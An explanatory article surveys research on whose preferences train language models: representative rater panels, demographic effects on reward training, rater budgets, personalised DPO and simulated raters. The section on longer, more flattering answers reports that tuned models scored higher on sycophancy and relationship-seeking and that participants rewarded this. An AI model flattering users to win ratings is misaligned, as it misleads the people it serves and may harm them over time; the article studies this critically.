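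GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, and it favored length only slightly, ranking the longer answer higher 53.7% of the time. These checks show that the judge was consistent, but not that the American public would have ranked the answers the same way.

Sana and colleagues report no result for the obvious control, a panel of 145 raters chosen at random, without quotas. If random panels also beat the full dataset, the explanation would be small size or repetition. If panels with quotas did better on average than random ones, representativeness would explain the difference. Since any single panel can do well by chance, the test would need perhaps 20 of each kind, which should be feasible with the smallest of the three models.

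Until someone runs that test, the most informative comparison in the paper is between the model trained with weights for all raters and the model trained without weights. Both learned from the same pairs for the same number of steps and moved almost the same distance from their starting point. The weighted model won 52.0% of the time, with an interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. Some of this small gain may come from giving each rater an equal say before applying the weights, which the unweighted version didn't do. A small effect is unsurprising if demographic traits explain only a few per cent of the variation in ratings, as they did in PluriHarms.

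A later version of the work, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds other panel sizes, other weighting methods and a second preference dataset. It describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The single panel did best on PRISM, but weighting everyone was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. So a developer can't assume that a small representative panel will beat a larger pool.

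### Who rates, and what developers do with the ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of who supplies the ratings with the effects of more technical choices. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

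The answers came from a small model without safety training, so that people would see some offensive ones. According to the extended version of the paper, the team varied the answers by sometimes telling the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

The team then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven base models, and GPT-4o mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035.

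In all three cases, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored higher. Women had rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and liberals and white people had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservatives and Black people did, respectively. When a group rates an answer lower, training pushes the model further away from similar answers.

For toxicity, the study allows a comparison with several other decisions:

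| Decision | Change | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Women instead of men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five options instead of three | 0.017 |
| Rating scale | Five options instead of two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Average rating instead of majority vote | 0.071 |
| Disagreement | Every rating instead of majority vote | 0.084 |
| Disagreement | Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |
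| Training method | DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' demographics. That is true of most rows in the table, but some of the technical choices also changed the amount of data. For example, the version with two options dropped every neutral rating. Comparing five options with three is fairer, and the effect of that change is only half as large as the effect of gender.

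Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings would have removed far more, leaving only around 260 answers. The large effect in that row could come from losing minority views, from losing most of the data, or from both. Comparing averaging with majority voting is a better test, because both give at most one rating per answer. Averaging still did much better. However, with about three raters per answer and five options, some answers would have had no majority, so majority voting may also have lost data.

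The ranking of decisions also depends on the quality being rated. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083, and the gap between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.049, more than half as large. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242, and the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that.

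A larger reduction in toxicity isn't necessarily better for everyone, because men and women disagreed about which answers were toxic, and the scores come from a language model with its own standard. The rating scale and the handling of disagreement mainly changed how far the models moved towards that standard, while changing the raters can change what the standard should be.

The group differences also warrant caution because all seven base models learned from the same raters. Repeating the training across models shows only that the effects don't depend on one model. Just 138 of the raters were Black, and they supplied about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, so another 138 Black raters might have produced a noticeably different model. The study's confidence intervals don't cover that possibility.

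### More people or more ratings from each

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons. It could ask 10,000 people for one each or 100 people for 100 each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed this choice mathematically. They assume that each rater comes at random from the target population. With $m$ raters and $n$ comparisons from each, the difference between a reward model's average loss on the data and its average loss on the population is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

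$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much people's average losses differ. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the effect of $V_{\text{within}}$. This formula applies to a reward model fixed in advance, but the version for a model trained on the data behaves similarly.

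If $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limits are:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Upper limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

As with the design effect, collecting more comparisons from the same 100 people soon stops helping. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is always lowest when the rater for each one is drawn separately at random.

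Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible. Each new rater has to read the instructions and pass any screening, which costs money before the first comparison. If that costs as much as $c$ comparisons, a standard formula from survey design puts the best number per person at

$$n = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

With the variances above and $c = 25$, the answer is 10 comparisons per rater. That is far below the roughly 1,470 in the earlier example with 115 raters. The advice depends on random recruitment, because adding raters from a skewed panel doesn't correct the skew.

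### More raters per prompt or more prompts

The developer must also decide how many people should judge the same answers. Most of the direct evidence comes from other kinds of rating. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated different ways of spending a fixed budget on labels for emotions in conversations. Spreading the labels over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 combinations tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Additional labels for the same item still helped, but with diminishing returns. In one collection, the first extra label cut a measure of prediction error by 0.583 and the next by 0.221.

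The answer changes when researchers are testing models instead of training them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many ratings are needed to show reliably that one model is better than another. That number rose when the analysis accounted for the similarity among ratings from the same person. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

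These findings are compatible because broad coverage helped in the budget simulation, while a reliable test requires a precise result. A developer might therefore collect one or two ratings for most training prompts, and many more for each prompt in a small test set where it wants to see how people disagree.

### Choosing whose answers to pay for

A developer can save money by having a language model guess most people's choices and paying for human answers only where they would help most. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide the paid answers among people. Their main tests use personas, fictional people with written profiles and synthetic preferences. In these tests, buying an answer means revealing a persona's recorded choice.

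Their method, WAPA, gives each persona a score $U_i$ for how well the training labels represent it. The score is one minus the average squared error of its labels, and a purchased answer has no error. WAPA buys one answer at a time, choosing the comparison that adds most to overall welfare. That gain is roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the expected error in the guess for persona $i$ on prompt $j$, $M$ is the number of prompts and $w_i$ is the priority that the developer gives the persona. Three other language models help to estimate the error, because a guess that they contradict is more likely to be wrong. The number $\rho$ controls how much extra weight badly represented personas receive. At $\rho = 1$ they receive none. At $\rho = -5$, a persona with a score of 0.75 counts about twice as much as one with 0.90.

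WAPA improved the labels for almost everyone when the budget was enough to buy 20% of the answers. In a collection of African personas, the average score was 81.9% with guesses alone, 85.5% when the answers to buy were chosen at random, and 90.4% with WAPA under equal priorities. For the worst-represented tenth, the corresponding figures were 77.1%, 81.8% and 87.5%.

When $\rho = 1$ and the developer doubled the weight of one chosen tenth of the personas, that tenth received over a third of the purchases. Its score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but this left less money for personas outside it whose preferences the language model guessed badly. Setting $\rho$ to −5 reduced this harm, but the chosen group also gained less.

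Ding and colleagues then trained models on the labels. With extra weight on both the chosen group and badly represented personas, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that buying every answer would have brought. Finding the wrong guesses mattered more than choosing whose to fix first, which hardly affected the trained models. In two collections, four priority settings changed each measure by at most 0.13 percentage points, while WAPA beat random purchases by at least 0.37 points.

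In a small check, 13 people ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited a persona. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random purchases and 2.31 for buying everything. The raters judged what a fictional person would want, so their rankings are weak evidence of how satisfied real users would be.

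## Two substitutes for a representative pool: personal models and simulated raters

A representative pool is slow and expensive to recruit, so developers have looked for ways to do without one. They could fit the model to each user's preferences instead of the average preferences of other people, or use a language model to simulate the missing raters. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas on people who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier.

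### A learned vector for each user

Chatbots usually personalise their answers by adding a description of the user to the prompt. Personalised DPO (P-DPO) instead learns about users from their ratings. It gives each rater $u$ a vector, a set of numbers that the model reads as if it were ten extra word fragments at the start of the prompt:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk} V_k$$

All raters share the components $V_k$, but each has their own weights $w_{uk}$. Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together. Two devout raters could end up with similar weights even if neither had mentioned religion.

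The loss extends ordinary DPO. Let $s_\theta(x,y,u)$ be the DPO score of answer $y$ when the model has user $u$'s vector. For triple $i$, from rater $u_i$, define the margin $m_i(u) = s_\theta(x_i,a_i,u) - s_\theta(x_i,b_i,u)$ between the preferred answer and the other one. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha \log\sigma\big(m_i(u_i)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(m_i(u_0)\big)\Big]$$

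The first term trains the model to rank the pair correctly using the rater's own vector. The second does the same with a generic vector $u_0$ shared by all raters, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The model uses $u_0$ for someone who has never rated anything.

A personal model of this kind still depends on the pool. It starts by assigning a newcomer the pool's common preferences. Even after the newcomer rates some answers, the model can only represent their preferences as a blend of components that other people's ratings helped to shape. If the pool included no devout people, the blend may not capture a preference for religious replies to grief.

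### Four models and 530 returning raters

In September 2025 Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, each of whom compared four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The pooled model was the same Llama after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the personal model used P-DPO on those ratings. The prompted model was an 8B or 70B Llama given a description of the participant, either basic demographics or a longer profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data.

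Participants chose four topics: one of any kind, one that reflected their values, one that was controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not covered the last of these. For each topic, participants sent an opening message and picked their favourite of four models' answers. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100.

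| Model | Picked after the first answer | Odds of being picked, relative to generic | Rating after the conversation, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Both tuned models, personal and pooled, beat the generic and prompted ones, and their advantage was similar on all four topics. Pooled training alone produced about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The personal model's remaining 1.5-point lead in ratings was statistically significant, but its lead over the pooled model in the final rankings was not.

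Kirk and colleagues suggest that the difference is small partly because people's questions already reveal something about their tastes, so a pooled model can learn to answer different kinds of question differently. PRISM also has only a few dozen ratings per person, which is little data for learning an individual's taste.

The poor result for prompting may not apply to leading chatbots. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect stronger models to make better use of a description.

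### Longer, more specific and more flattering

First answers averaged 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. At that rate, length alone would give the tuned models odds of about $1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$ against the generic model, and the prompted model about 0.82. Length could therefore explain most of the pooled model's early advantage and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

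GPT-5.4 also scored the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.46 higher on specificity, 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool). Among answers of equal length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying each trait's score difference by its associated rating increase gives rough contributions of 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking.

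More specific answers are an improvement for most purposes. The other two traits are more worrying, because participants gave their ratings within minutes and the study couldn't show how months of flattery would affect them. Training a personal model offers no obvious protection, since a user who rewards flattery teaches the model to flatter them.

### What the experiment says about diverse data

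Training on this diverse pool did not produce a model that suited nobody, which is a risk when people want contradictory things. The ratings also remained relevant. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of these participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32%, yet 92% still agreed with the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023.

But both tuned models learned from all of PRISM, so the experiment didn't test a narrow pool. A model tuned on the same number of ratings from, say, British students might have become just as specific, wordy and warm, and so might have done just as well. Researchers would need to add that model to the comparison before crediting diversity with the gain.

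The pooled model's training data included the participants' own ratings, so the results don't show how well the model suits people who weren't in PRISM. About 42% of the participants who returned were born in Britain or the United States, and 63% were white.

### The case for simulated raters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model that picks the better answer. It can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). Simulated raters are more ambitious, because the model judges answers as a particular person or group would.

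Simulated raters can cost far less than human ones. For *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) paid $114 to have GPT-4o and Claude rate more than 5,000 comments and emails several times each under different prompts. Researchers developing a new training method may also need fresh feedback at every step. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to collect this feedback from people.

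Simulation could also cover groups that are hard to recruit. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked GPT models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women.

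Matching the average of four raters is a low standard. Suppose that 60% of a group would call a comment toxic. The average of four yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of $0.6 \times 0.4 / 4 = 0.06$, so a model could match it while missing the true share by about 24 percentage points. Asking 40 people would cut the typical error to about 8 points, whereas asking the same model repeatedly helped only a little. Simulated raters also can't give a developer the authority that real participants could. Amin and colleagues still recommend human raters for rare groups, for combinations such as ethnicity with age, and wherever people's participation matters in itself.

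Privacy is a more limited advantage, because a rater can be invented without personal information, but imitating a real person requires it. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 on average when it used their explicit judgements or stated preferences, and at 53 when it inferred their tastes from sources such as chat history or demographics.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

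Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographics, their description of ideal AI behaviour and their account of their own values. In one version, it read the person's real conversations and then ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same four themes before ranking them.

In both versions, the simulated estimates of the models' popularity correlated closely with the human estimates (0.98 and 0.99). But the test covered only four models, and the version given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the human result in the study's closest comparison.

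Individual judgements were much worse. The last column below shows approximately what share of model pairs was in the right order, converted from the study's rank correlations.

| Source of the ranking | Favourite model correct | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
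| The person's own 0–100 scores | 68.8% | 79% |

People gave their scores and rankings in the same session and would probably have agreed with themselves less if the two were a month apart, but the gap is still wide.

The order of presentation explains part of this. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. People chose the model in each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, this bias largely cancels out in the overall ranking, but it still distorts individual judgements.

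The simulated conversations also varied much less than people's. GPT-4o often raised stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or news from after the model's training. Variety fell most for emotional wellbeing, the topic on which people's conversations had differed most. A developer who tested a mental-health assistant with simulated conversations would miss many of the problems users bring to it.

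Simulated users were also more flattering than real ones, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2. In conversations with real users, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other. In simulated conversations, the model became less flattering after a flattering message from the user. A test with simulated users could therefore miss this escalation.

Zollo and colleagues tried to get more variety by building simulated users from random mixtures of ten reward models. A majority of these users preferred the same answer on only about half of prompts, compared with nearly 90% when the researchers prompted a reward model with written personas. Greater variety doesn't make the simulated users accurate, and the researchers don't claim that they closely resemble people. A mixture also can't represent tastes that none of the ten models has learned.

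### Do newer models imitate people better?

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple method. Tests of later models show some progress, mostly in predicting averages.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers dealing with an AI service agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, the best model scored 76.0, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o scored 71.2, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale.

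Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why simulations that match human averages may not greatly reduce the amount of human data needed. They studied "digital twins", simulations that draw on a real person's answers to hundreds of questions. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But the correlation between a person's departure from the average and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would respond unusually.

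If $\rho$ is that correlation, twins can reduce the number of people a study needs by a fraction of at most $\rho^2$, even if twins are unlimited and free. The highest correlation in 12 experiments was 0.26, which allows a reduction of at most about 7%. Making up for a 10% shortfall in participants would require a correlation of at least $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$.

Those twins used GPT-4.1-mini. In a further test on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, switching to GPT-5.4 cut the average error from 44.8 to 23.3 points but raised the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.22. These were behavioural studies, so the figures for preference data could differ.

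The closest test on preference data used older models. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters judged pairs of answers from HH, with "neutral" as a third option. Language models then predicted each rater's new judgements from up to eight past ones. With the recommended setting, the predictions were right 58% of the time on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness. Averaged over all settings, they were no more accurate than always guessing the rater's most common choice.

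When a rater disagreed with the majority, the models were right 36% to 37% of the time, barely above the one in three expected from random guessing. Raters who often disagreed with others were the hardest to simulate, which is a serious problem if the goal is to supply views that the pool lacks. Recordings of raters explaining their choices helped most, but they take the most human time to collect.

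### Telling a model which group to imitate

A developer who wants a group's view rather than one person's can put demographic details in the prompt. Schäfer and colleagues found that without these details, GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black raters' than from white raters' on five-point scales of offensiveness and politeness. The differences were small, and demographics explained little of the gap between models and people. Adding irrelevant details, such as a house number and star sign, sometimes changed the models' ratings more than adding demographics did.

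*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 23 open models judged how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. Without a demographic profile, the post-trained models' judgments were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile made almost no difference to these models on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. When asked to judge as a Black person, they matched Black raters less closely than when given no profile, and the largest loss was for Black women on offensiveness.

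The table shows how each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the overall human average and how far the matching profile moved the models' ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Change produced by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced one for women that human raters did not show. The models already tended to rate the comments as more offensive than people did, so a further increase moved their ratings further from those of the people they were simulating.

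Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's view of it often comes from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their results with a measure less sensitive to this, but the exact figures are uncertain. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and current commercial models may do better. In the earlier test on European opinion, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 usually moved their estimates for a group in the right direction. Even so, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that simulated populations can flatten or caricature groups and reinforce stereotypes if they replace real respondents.

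### The circularity objection

A simulator trained on skewed data may reproduce the skew it is supposed to correct. For example, a model trained mostly on secular raters' judgments could simulate a devout rater poorly, and its ratings would then train the next model. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), which used AI personas as its standard of human preference, lists this kind of circularity among its limitations.

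Using language models to simulate raters isn't completely circular, because the models also learn from text by people who never rated anything. Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic profiles helped nearly all the models that had only been pre-trained, and that every group benefited on average. The losses for minorities appeared in post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training also uses data other than preferences, so this doesn't prove that raters caused the losses.

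Lai and colleagues suspect pre-training instead. The group whose judgements their models matched worst was the largest in the rater pool, with 169 people. They argue that if the bias comes from pre-training, recruiting more varied raters is unlikely to remove it unless developers also change how they pre-train or adapt the model. Under either explanation, a simulator can have the same bias as the model it helps train.

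Developers can correct some of this with a small set of human ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using human ratings to correct the AI's bias works better than simply mixing the two kinds of label. For an average, a standard correction is

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{AI share on all comparisons} + (\text{human share} - \text{AI share})\text{ on the checked ones}$$

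Suppose a simulator picks the secular reply to a grieving user in 70% of 10,000 comparisons, and people rate 500 of the same comparisons. If those people represent the chatbot's users, 45% of whom prefer the secular reply, the corrected figure is $70 + (45 - 70) = 45\%$. If the raters come from the skewed pool in the earlier example, where 60% prefer it, the corrected figure is 60%. The developer may need fewer human raters, but those raters still have to be representative.
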